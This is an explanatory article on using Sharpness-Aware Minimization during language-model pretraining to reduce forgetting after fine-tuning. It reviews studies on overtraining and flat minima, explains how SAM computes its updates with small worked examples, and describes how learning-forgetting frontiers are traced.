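# Sharpness-Aware Minimization in pretraining: making language models forget less when they are fine-tuned

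## Why can a better pretrained model become a worse fine-tuned model?

Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), published by Pierre Foret and colleagues in 2021, is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training searches for weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that produce few errors. SAM searches for weights that still produce few errors after being changed slightly. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) applied SAM to the pretraining of language models, hoping to get models that keep more of what they learned when developers train them further on something else. Studies since 2022 suggest that the usual measure of a pretrained model often fails to identify the best starting point for this further training, which is a reason to try methods like SAM.

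### How developers train a language model, and then change it

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss measures how well it predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0, while a loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 20. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is about 20 when the loss is 3.

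The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. An optimizer is a rule for using gradients to update the weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, also uses running averages of past gradients to give each weight its own step size. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which they call annealing. The model they have at the end of pretraining is the base model.

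Few people use a base model as it is. Developers fine-tune it, which means they train it further on a smaller dataset to teach it a task, a domain or a way of behaving, such as following instructions. Training works as before, but the loss is now computed only on the new data. If a model is being fine-tuned on mathematics problems, for example, an update that worsens its French can still lower the loss. Researchers call this damage forgetting, and measure it as a rise in the pretraining loss or a fall in scores on general benchmarks.

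Developers mostly tune pretraining for the lowest pretraining loss or the best base-model benchmark scores, and they assume that the better base model will still be better after fine-tuning.

### Two valleys

A network with a single weight shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose its pretraining loss curve has two valleys, one narrow and one wide, which both bottom out at a loss of 3.00. We can't tell from the loss alone which valley pretraining ended in. Near the bottom of each, the curve is a parabola, so moving the weight a distance d from the bottom raises the loss by ½·a·d², where a is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. If a is 100 in the narrow valley and 1 in the wide one, and fine-tuning moves the weight by 0.1, the pretraining loss rises to 3.50 in the narrow valley and 3.005 in the wide one.

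If the narrow valley is slightly deeper, with its floor at 2.95, it holds the better base model. But the same move raises that model's loss to 3.45, compared with 3.005 for the model in the wide valley, so it is worse after fine-tuning.

Sharpness generally means how steeply the loss rises when the weights move a little, and a flat minimum is one with low sharpness. A real model has up to billions of weights, and its loss can curve by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its entry for weights i and j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. Papers often summarize the Hessian by its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, or by its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is proportional to the average curvature across directions.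 Fine-tuning moves the weights in one particular direction, and neither number necessarily gives the curvature in that direction.

The picture also assumes that the weight moves by the same distance in both valleys and that the walls stay parabolic all the way up. Experiments are needed to tell whether real models behave like this.

### Overtraining

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest demonstration that a better base model can fine-tune worse. It examines the practice of pretraining on ever more text, which developers follow because the base model keeps improving. According to a well-known rule of thumb, pretraining uses computing power most efficiently at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or weight. Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ninety times as many as this rule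 suggests.

Springer and colleagues studied three open models with publicly released checkpoints, OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber-7B. They took checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on two instruction-following datasets, Anthropic-HH and TULU, and on LLaVA, which is used to train a language model to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint they tried several learning rates and kept the one that worked best on the fine-tuning task, so a badly chosen learning rate can't easily explain the outcome.

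The OLMo-1B base model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it fell to the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on the image data gave more mixed results. Scores on image questions kept rising with more pretraining, while some general language skills got worse, most visibly on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

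"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" calls this effect catastrophic overtraining: beyond some token budget, more pretraining makes a model worse after it is modified. The reversal came at about 2.5 trillion tokens for OLMo-1B, but none appeared in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models up to 3 trillion tokens. All the reversals the paper lists for full-sized models come from one pretraining run of one model, so the evidence is narrower than the name suggests. The paper also acknowledges that the learning rate falls during a run, so a later checkpoint differs from an earlier one in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens seen.

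To remove it, they pretrained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, and annealed the learning rate to zero in every run. Before fine-tuning the models, they tried a cruder change, adding random noise to the weights. Noise of a fixed size raised perplexity by an amount that grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, which they call progressive sensitivity. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the noisy model improves too. Later, sensitivity grows faster than the base model improves, so the noisy model's perplexity starts to rise. With larger noise, this rise begins after fewer tokens.

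Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same U-shaped curve. It moved the weights a distance that was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining. So moving the weights about the same distance degraded the longer-trained models more.

A developer would choose the learning rate separately for each model. A smaller rate does less damage, but the model may also learn less. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each task, web-text perplexity still got worse with heavy pretraining after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks they plotted, including mathematics and Python code. On two of the six, performance on the fine-tuning task eventually declined too. The developer avoids these losses if the best learning rate shrinks quickly as pretraining goes on, but if it barely changes, both the old skills and the new task suffer.

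One explanation for the growing sensitivity comes from a toy model, a two-layer linear network of width d. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the weights that carry the feature also multiply any noise in the neighbouring layer, and noise of size γ then raises the loss by 2dγ²σ. For strong features, the gain is larger than this increase. Once σ drops below 2dγ², each newly learned feature makes the noisy network worse, though it still improves the clean one. On this account, the late stages of pretraining are spent learning fine detail that matters little if lost.

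For small enough changes to the weights, progressive sensitivity is the same thing as growing sharpness. If the loss is exactly quadratic, random noise raises it on average by half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness. Springer and colleagues found that this formula held in their small models for tiny perturbations. For larger ones, including the changes made by fine-tuning on a news dataset, the loss rose well above what the Hessian predicted. They therefore treat sensitivity as the broader phenomenon and sharpness at the minimum as one part of it.

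### Is it really the number of tokens?

Other groups have found related effects and disagree about the cause. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo models less stable during fine-tuning, meaning that small disturbances more easily send them to a different solution.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem to learning rate annealing. They estimated sharpness from how much a model's predictions change under random weight noise, and tracked it through the checkpoints of five language models. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had a learning rate that stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Sharpness stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply when the learning rate dropped. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.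 Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The token count may also matter, because the small models of Springer and colleagues all finished at a learning rate of zero and still grew more sensitive with more tokens. But a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so that experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

The penalty for long pretraining also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the OLMo-1B checkpoints by shifting gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss, instead of switching abruptly. This reduced the penalty, as did mixing some pretraining text into the data throughout fine-tuning. That helps developers who still have access to the pretraining data, but people who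 download an open model usually don't.

The reversal can also happen without extra tokens. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues varied weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights toward zero during training. With the common value of 0.1, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model reached a pretraining loss of 2.609. Values of 0.3 and 1.0 gave worse losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but noticeably better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

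The choice of optimizer can have the same effect. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer popular for its speed, in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon gave the lower pretraining loss at every budget. With little pretraining data, it also gave the better model after fine-tuning, counting both what the model learned and what it forgot. With enough data, AdamW gave the better fine-tuned model. On a dataset of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for models of 30 million parameters and at only 10 for models of 600 million, which is half the usual rule of thumb for efficient training. If that trend continues, the problem could also affect large models trained on ordinary amounts of data. Li, Gai and colleagues explain the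 reversal by how far the right token's score stands above the spread of the wrong tokens' scores, not by the curvature of the loss.

### Where the idea of flatness came from

The suspicion that flatness at the end of pretraining matters later predates the work on overtraining. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (Mehta, Patil and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2021) found that when networks learn several tasks in sequence, pretrained ones forget less of the earlier tasks than ones that start from random weights. On a sequence of five text-classification tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 16.7 points for a pretrained DistilBERT, a small language model, and by 36.7 points for the same network starting from random weights. The pretrained networks also settled in flatter minima on each task.

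That comparison mixes flatness with everything else that pretraining provides, so another experiment tested flatness alone. Two versions of an image classifier, ResNet-18, were pretrained to read photographed house numbers, one with SAM and the other with an optimizer that tends to end in sharp minima. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 92.0% and 92.4%, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 340 for the SAM version and 1,420 for the other. Both versions then learned five tasks in succession, each of which was to tell two handwritten digits apart. The SAM version forgot 4.3 points on average, and the other forgot 7.6.

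This is close to the experiment that Watts and colleagues later ran on language models, but Mehta and colleagues measured how much the network forgot earlier fine-tuning tasks. They did not test whether it could still read house numbers, which is the kind of forgetting that matters here. The results also varied widely over the 25 task sequences, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. Flatness during fine-tuning reduced forgetting more than flatness beforehand. Fine-tuning sharp pretrained weights with SAM gave a figure of 3.7, and using SAM at both stages lowered it to 2.0.

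Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) extended this work to language models in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They wanted to compare models with equal pretraining loss, so that any later difference had to come from something else. This is hard to arrange with natural text because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so they generated artificial text from known rules, computed the minimum loss exactly, and trained models until they nearly reached it. They then measured how well the models' internal representations worked for a new classification task.

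Accuracy on the new task kept rising when pretraining continued after the pretraining loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss. The clearest comparison is between two models with 235 million parameters and a pretraining loss of 3.20. One was trained normally with AdamW and reached 55.7% on the new task, with a Hessian trace of 8.0. The other was trained with an added objective meant to worsen later performance without changing the pretraining loss. It reached 50.2%, with a trace of 19.3.

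Liu and colleagues also gave a reason why ordinary training might end up in a flat minimum. Even at the minimum, each batch of text gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights keep jittering. The team proved that this jitter makes the weights drift along the valley floor toward places where the trace is smaller. The proof applies to plain gradient descent on random batches and relies on some assumptions about the shape of the minimum.

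The 55.7 and 50.2 should be compared with caution, because Liu and colleagues built the second model to transfer badly, and its sharpness could be a by-product of that design rather than the cause of the poor score. The study also concerns how well a model learns a new task and doesn't address what it forgets. Its finding that extra training helps seems to directly contradict Springer and colleagues, who reply that pretraining on real web text hardly ever converges, so practical models don't reach the late phase that Liu and colleagues studied.

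Besides flatness, a model's internal representations may explain how well it fine-tunes. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of a set of cities, varying only the random seed. The models' final losses were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning on a new kind of question, their accuracy on city combinations left out of the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park traced the gap to each model's internal map of the cities. Copying a good model's map into a poor one raised the poor model's accuracy to about 0.28, while copying the good model's predictions had no effect. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) challenges the flatness explanation more directly. Among fine-tuned models with equal validation loss, an estimate of the Hessian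 trace, a measure of sharpness, did not reliably rank quality. But that test measured flatness after fine-tuning, and the claim here is about the flatness of the base model.

By 2026 there was good evidence that pretraining loss doesn't fully predict how well a model performs after fine-tuning, and suggestive evidence that flatness explains part of the gap. Nobody had yet deliberately pretrained language models to be flat and then measured how much of their pretraining they lost. Watts and colleagues set out to do this. They asked whether developers should choose the optimizer that gives the best base model or the one that gives the best model after others have fine-tuned it, compressed it or otherwise changed its weights.

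## How is SAM's min-max objective used during pretraining?

Ordinary pretraining minimizes L(w), the pretraining loss at the weights w. Watts and colleagues used SAM to minimize something else, the highest loss anywhere within a distance ρ of w:

minimize over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ε is a list of changes, one for each weight, and ‖ε‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ρ (rho) is the perturbation radius. The inner problem is to find the most harmful change within this radius, and the outer problem is to find weights for which even that change does little harm. The objective also equals L(w) plus one measure of sharpness, the rise in loss from w to the worst point nearby.

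The radius ρ determines how much extra loss SAM trades for flatness. In the previous section's example, the narrow valley has its floor at 2.95 and the wide valley has its floor at 3.00. With ρ = 0.05, the worst loss within ρ of the narrow floor is 2.95 + ½·100·0.05² = 3.075, and near the wide floor it is about 3.001, so SAM's objective is lower in the wide valley. With ρ = 0.01, the two values are 2.955 and 3.000, so the objective is lower in the narrow valley.

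In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced SAM to help image classifiers do better on images they had not seen in training, rather than to reduce forgetting. They proved that, under some conditions, the loss on new data is at most the highest training loss at nearby weights plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. In their experiments, SAM cut the ImageNet test error of ResNet-152, a large classifier, from 20.3% to 18.4%. It also found flatter minima. In a smaller classifier, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 1 with SAM and about 24 without it.

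Nobody was going to change those classifiers' weights after training, so the perturbation was only a training device. In the work of Watts and colleagues, it stands in for the changes that fine-tuning or compression will later make to the weights.

### Finding the worst nearby point cheaply

Solving the inner problem exactly would mean searching through millions of dimensions at every training step. SAM uses a shortcut. If ε is small, the loss near w is almost a straight slope:

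L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + g·ε

where g is the gradient at w, and g·ε multiplies each weight's slope by its change and adds up the results. For a fixed length of ε, this sum is largest when ε points the same way as g. So the approximate worst change is a step of length ρ straight uphill:

ε* = ρ·g/‖g‖

Dividing by ‖g‖ makes the step equally long whether the gradient is large or small.

Foret and colleagues checked the one-step shortcut by taking several smaller uphill steps instead. For most of training, one step reached nearly as high a loss as several. Near the end, five steps reached a loss about 3% higher on one image dataset, but the final test error was the same.

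SAM takes a second shortcut when it computes the gradient needed to minimize L(w + ε*). Changing w affects the loss at w + ε* directly, but it also changes the direction of the uphill step ε*, which depends on the gradient at w. The exact derivative therefore includes a correction for this change in direction, and the correction involves the Hessian. Software can compute it without writing out the whole matrix, but this takes extra computation. Foret and colleagues left the correction out and used only the gradient at w + ε*.

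Leaving out the correction should do little harm while the gradient is large. The step already points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so turning it slightly hardly changes how high the loss gets. The correction is proportional to ρ², while SAM's main effect on the gradient is proportional to ρ. But when the gradient is close to zero, a small change in w can turn the step sharply, and the correction grows. The experiments of Foret and colleagues are consistent with this, since the updates with and without the correction pointed in nearly the same direction for the first half of training and drifted apart near the end. The version without the correction had the lower test error, which surprised them and which they could not explain.

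### One step of pretraining

In the small models of Watts and colleagues, one step of pretraining with SAM goes as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of 256 text sequences, each up to 1,024 tokens long.
2. It computes the loss on this batch at the current weights w, and the first gradient, g₁.
3. It moves the weights uphill to w + ρ·g₁/‖g₁‖.
4. It runs the same batch through the network again and computes the second gradient, g₂, at this raised point.
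5. It puts the weights back to w.
6. It gives g₂ to AdamW, which updates w as if g₂ were the ordinary gradient.

The first gradient only decides where to look. It never enters the update itself, and neither does the uphill move, which step 5 undoes.

Watts and colleagues used AdamW as SAM's base optimizer in their runs and say so in their appendix, although they also write the final update there as plain gradient descent, subtracting the learning rate times g₂ from w. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) describe SAM as having two separable parts, an inner step that picks the raised point and an outer step that turns the gradient found there into an update. The outer step can use AdamW, Muon or plain gradient descent.

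Using AdamW limits how SAM can alter training, because AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If SAM made one weight's gradient four times as large at every step, AdamW would cancel the increase and training would not change. SAM can therefore alter training only where it changes a weight's gradient by different factors at different steps, or reverses its sign. Most of the theory of SAM assumes plain gradient descent, where this cancelling doesn't happen.

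### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is

L = ½(100x² + y²)

The loss curves sharply along x, with a curvature of 100, and gently along y, with a curvature of 1. If the current weights are x = 0.01 and y = 1, the slope is 100 × 0.01 = 1 along x and 1 × 1 = 1 along y. The ordinary gradient is therefore (1, 1), with equal components even though the curvature along x is 100 times as large.

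With ρ = 0.05, SAM moves both weights uphill by about 0.035, to x = 0.045 and y = 1.035. The gradient there is (4.54, 1.04). The slope along the steep direction has more than quadrupled, while the slope along the shallow one has barely changed.

With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.005, an ordinary step moves x from 0.010 to 0.005, while a SAM step moves it past the minimum at x = 0 to −0.013. Both steps leave y at about 0.995. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that on a bowl like this one, SAM ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum along the steepest direction and never settles there. In this example, it jumps between x = 0.017 and x = −0.017.

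This hopping achieves nothing in the example, because a perfect bowl has the same curvature everywhere. It matters when the valley gets wider along its floor. Suppose the loss is ½·a·x², where the curvature a falls by 10 for every unit that y increases. On the floor, where x = 0, the loss is zero for every y, so ordinary gradient descent does not move along it. But at a raised point with x = 0.05, the loss is lower where the valley is wider. The slope along y is ½ × (−10) × 0.05² = −0.0125, so a descent step increases y. SAM takes its gradient from raised points like this one, so it drifts slowly along the floor toward the wider part of the valley.

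### Loss plus ρ times the gradient norm

A simpler formula describes most of what SAM does while the gradient is still sizeable. Putting the uphill step ε* into the straight-slope approximation gives

L(w + ε*) ≈ L(w) + ρ·‖g‖

since a step of length ρ along a slope of steepness ‖g‖ climbs by ρ·‖g‖. Zhong and colleagues derive the same form for other ways of measuring the length of the step. SAM therefore behaves roughly like ordinary training with an added penalty on the length of the gradient, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

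The gradient that SAM uses agrees with this formula. Near w, the gradient changes at a rate given by the Hessian H, so

g₂ ≈ g + ρ·Hg/‖g‖

and the second term is exactly the derivative of ρ·‖g‖. In the two-weight example it comes to (3.54, 0.04), which is the difference between SAM's gradient and the ordinary one. The Hessian enters here although SAM never computes it, because comparing the gradient at two nearby points reveals the curvature between them.

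The formula is less accurate as an estimate of the loss itself. In the example, the loss is 0.505 and ρ·‖g‖ is 0.071, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.576 after the uphill step, but the true value is 0.639. The difference of 0.063 comes from a term the formula leaves out, which is ½ρ² times the curvature along that step.

This smaller curvature term determines which minimum SAM favors. Wen and colleagues point out that the gradient is zero at the bottom of every valley, narrow or wide, so the penalty ρ·‖g‖ is zero there too. That leaves only the curvature term, whose size depends on which way the gradient points as it shrinks.

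### Which kind of sharpness does SAM reduce?

Wen and colleagues analyzed SAM in two extreme cases. In the first, full-batch SAM, the optimizer computes each gradient on the whole training set. Training then has two phases. SAM first follows ordinary gradient descent down to the floor of a valley in the loss. It then oscillates across the floor, and because the oscillations are largest in the steepest direction, the gradient gradually lines up with that direction. Each uphill step now follows the direction of sharpest curvature, and the drift along the floor lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. This second phase is slow because each step reduces the sharpness by an amount proportional to the learning rate times ρ².

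SAM targets the largest eigenvalue because of the second shortcut, which Foret and colleagues took to save time. Wen and colleagues showed that an optimizer that minimized L(w + ε*) exactly, including the correction for how ε* turns as w changes, would instead favour minima where the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is low, and that eigenvalue is nearly useless as a measure of flatness.

In the second case, each batch contains a single training example. In the setting of the proof, the loss on one example curves in only one direction at the minimum, so its Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue. The gradient for that example must lie almost along that direction, and a SAM step lowers that eigenvalue. Over many steps with different examples, SAM lowers the average of these eigenvalues, which equals the trace of the full Hessian.

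Minimizing the largest eigenvalue can conflict with minimizing the trace. If one minimum has eigenvalues 100 and 1 and another has 60 and 50, the second has the smaller largest eigenvalue, but the first has the smaller trace (101 against 110). The trace seems the more useful target for pretraining. If nobody knows in which direction fine-tuning will move the weights, it is reasonable to reduce the average curvature over all directions, which is proportional to the trace.

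Watts and colleagues expected their runs to resemble the second case. A batch of 256 sequences is a tiny fraction of a corpus of billions of tokens, so each uphill step follows the slope for those few texts rather than the average slope for the whole corpus. They call this an intuition, and it goes well beyond what the theory proves. The proof needs a batch of exactly one example, and Wen and colleagues give a counterexample with only two. If the losses on two examples are steepest in different directions, no single set of weights can align each example's gradient with its own steepest direction. Even one sequence contains up to about a thousand separate predictions, so a batch of 256 contains up to about a quarter of a million. The proof also assumes a very small ρ and learning rate, plain gradient descent, and a model that fits every example perfectly, which no language model does with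 real text.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that batch size affects how much SAM helps. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, found that raising ρ lowered the largest eigenvalue with both small and large batches. But it improved accuracy on new images only with small batches, and with large ones it could reduce accuracy slightly. So lowering the largest eigenvalue doesn't guarantee better accuracy on new images. Foret and colleagues had found something similar when they divided each batch among several chips, let each chip compute its own uphill step, and averaged the resulting gradients. The fewer examples each uphill step was based on, the better the classifier did on new images. Dividing the same batch among a different number of chips can therefore change what SAM does.

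These studies measured accuracy on new data, and the effect on forgetting could be different. Watts and colleagues had to measure whether SAM reduces the curvature that matters for fine-tuning.

### Settings and cost

Watts and colleagues set ρ to 0.05 after some tuning on small models and used the same value at every model size. Foret and colleagues had also recommended 0.05 as a default, after trying values from 0.01 to 0.5 on image classifiers.

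Spread over about 60 million weights, a SAM step of length ρ = 0.05 changes each weight by roughly 6 millionths on average. AdamW typically moves each weight ten times as much in one update at the peak learning rate of 0.0003 used in the longest run at that size. Fine-tuning makes many such updates, so at ordinary learning rates it moves the weights much further than ρ. SAM flattens the loss close to the base model's weights, but Watts and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not guarantee low loss further out, where the loss may no longer look like a parabola.

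SAM's main drawback is that it roughly doubles the computation per step. Each step needs two gradients where AdamW needs one, and the second can't start until the first has finished. For this reason, Watts and colleagues also tried SAM in only the last phase of pretraining. The extra computation also makes it harder to compare SAM fairly with other optimizers. Foret and colleagues let their runs without SAM train for up to twice as long and kept the better result. In their main comparison, Watts and colleagues give both optimizers the same number of tokens, so SAM uses about twice the computation. Giving AdamW twice as many tokens would even out the computation but, given the findings on overtraining, might not help AdamW.

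### Before and after the later task is known

A developer could also use SAM during fine-tuning to reduce forgetting. The algorithm would be the same, but L would be the loss on the new data, so SAM would flatten that loss and any protection for older abilities would be indirect. In pretraining, SAM flattens the pretraining loss, and forgetting is a later rise in that same loss.

A developer who waits until fine-tuning has the advantage of knowing the task. During pretraining nobody knows it, and Watts and colleagues note that knowing it would not be enough, because the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights depends on the final base model, which doesn't exist yet. SAM in pretraining therefore has to protect against weight changes in general. But people who later download the model can fine-tune it with ordinary AdamW, as Watts and colleagues did in their tests.

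Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, tested SAM during fine-tuning. They trained Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and then on a second dataset, and measured its average score on general benchmarks after each stage. The score was 51.9 after Alpaca. Further training on Open-Platypus, a collection of reasoning problems, lowered it to 45.2 with AdamW, but with SAM it was 52.2. When the second dataset was MetaMathQA, which contains mathematics problems, the score was 45.1 with AdamW and 48.9 with SAM, so SAM prevented only part of the drop. On Open-Platypus, Llama2-13B gave a similar result to the 7B model. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, showed no forgetting with AdamW, so there was none for SAM to reduce.

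These figures probably overstate SAM's benefit. To equalize compute, Li, Fang and colleagues trained for two passes over the data with AdamW and one with SAM. A model trained with fewer updates usually forgets less, whichever optimizer is used. Their evidence that flatness reduced forgetting is also weak. It comes from three fine-tuned models whose average sharpness score rose only from 74.6 to 78.5, while their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.5 to 23.3.

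Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, applied SAM at a still later stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. This usually improves the model's first attempt, but it can also make rare correct solutions disappear, so the model no longer solves some problems that the base model solved occasionally. They applied SAM to the reinforcement learning loss at every fifth or tenth step, with some adjustments to the radius and the gradients. They call it the first use of SAM after pretraining, although Li, Fang and colleagues had used it in fine-tuning two years earlier.

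In a test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model had up to 256 attempts at each problem. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it could no longer solve 6.3% of the test problems that the base model had solved, and it had gained another 5.4%. With SAM, it lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. SAM barely slowed training. On a model with 3 billion parameters, a step took 90.6 seconds with SAM and 90.2 without it, presumably because writing the solutions takes most of the time.

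The share of problems solved within 256 attempts was higher with SAM in all six main comparisons, which covered two models and three reinforcement learning algorithms. But the gains were between 1.2 and 3.4 points, and with only three runs for each setting, most of the error ranges overlap. First-attempt accuracy was sometimes lower with SAM. On a set of programming problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised it from 42.3% to 56.7%, while the version with SAM reached 54.5%.

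## How is the tradeoff between learning and forgetting measured?

If one fine-tuned model has forgotten less than another, it may have learned less. With a learning rate of zero, for example, the weights don't change, so the pretraining loss doesn't rise, but the model learns nothing. A very low learning rate gives almost the same result. Comparing a single fine-tuned checkpoint from each of two base models therefore isn't enough to tell which base model is the better starting point.

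Using the same learning rate for both base models doesn't solve the problem, because a rate that suits one may be far too high for the other.

### A ranking that changed with the learning rate

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) plotted learning against forgetting for several lengths of training on code and mathematics. It compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. LoRA generally learned less and forgot less, but the pattern differed so much between datasets that Biderman and colleagues found it hard to say whether LoRA offered a better tradeoff. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well. LoRA still generally forgot less, though it could forget more at large learning rates.

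Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, also varied the learning rate. When they compared only the runs at the rate where each method learned best, LoRA forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had found. When they included the runs at every rate, the ranking reversed. For every LoRA model, there was a fully fine-tuned model that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning had looked worse only because it learned best at a high rate, where it also forgot more.

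### The learning-forgetting frontier

Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tune each base model many times with different settings. For each resulting model they record two losses. The fine-tuning loss, L_FT, comes from held-out text of the new dataset and measures learning. The pretraining loss, L_PT, comes from held-out pretraining text and measures what the model has kept. Lower is better for both. All the pairs that come from one base model w₀ and one dataset form its tradeoff set:

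T(w₀) = { (L_FT(w), L_PT(w)) for every model w fine-tuned from w₀ }

Many of these runs can be discarded because another run from the same base model did better on both losses. The remaining runs form the Pareto frontier, here called the learning-forgetting frontier. A developer choosing among them can lower one loss only by raising the other.

One base model is clearly better than another if its frontier has lower pretraining loss at every fine-tuning loss. If the frontiers cross, the better base model depends on how much the developer wants the model to learn. On their project page, Watts and colleagues place the best fine-tuned model at the knee of the frontier, the point beyond which a little more learning causes a lot of forgetting.

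### How Watts and colleagues trace it

The main experiments use base models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters and five fine-tuning datasets. StarCoder contains code, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and StackMathQA contains mathematics questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Tülu-3 contains examples for training models to follow instructions, and MusicPile contains text about music.

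Watts and colleagues list 43 fine-tuning learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, nearly half of them between 0.0001 and 0.001. The range is deliberately wide, and the highest rate is about 33 times the peak rate used to pretrain the 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens. Trying all 43 rates on all five datasets for 80 base models would take over 17,000 fine-tuning runs, but they report more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. Most frontiers therefore probably use only some of these rates.

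Each run lasts for one pass over the dataset or 10 million tokens, whichever comes first. With batches of 64 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, 10 million tokens is only about 150 updates. Four of the five datasets reach the 10-million-token limit. The paper's appendix lists StackMathQA as the exception, at 1.2 million tokens, but this looks like a mistake because the dataset has about 2 million questions. GSM8K, which has several thousand problems, fits the 1.2 million figure better.

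After each run, they compute both losses on fixed validation sets, so every model faces the same held-out texts.

Watts and colleagues fine-tune all their models with AdamW, whichever optimizer they used in pretraining. The fine-tuning optimizer has a large effect on forgetting. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with Muon raised its loss on general web text about 1.6 times as much as fine-tuning with AdamW, at equal fine-tuning loss. They suspect that part of the gap comes from switching optimizers, since the model had been pretrained with AdamW. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that models pretrained with either AdamW or Muon had better frontiers when fine-tuned with the same optimizer. AdamW is a natural choice for both groups of base models that Watts and colleagues compare,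 because SAM passes its gradient to AdamW. Any mismatch would affect the SAM models and make SAM look worse.

### A worked example

In this invented example, base model A has a pretraining loss of 3.40 and base model B has a slightly worse loss of 3.42. A developer fine-tunes each model four times on the same dataset.

| Learning rate | A: fine-tuning loss | A: pretraining loss | B: fine-tuning loss | B: pretraining loss | On the frontier? |
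|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2.80 | 3.41 | 2.81 | 3.43 | yes |
| 0.0001 | 2.70 | 3.46 | 2.71 | 3.47 | yes |
| 0.0004 | 2.62 | 3.80 | 2.60 | 3.56 | yes |
| 0.003 | 2.66 | 4.30 | 2.63 | 3.90 | no |

For both models, the run with the highest learning rate has a higher loss on both measures than the run at 0.0004, so each model's frontier consists of the other three runs.

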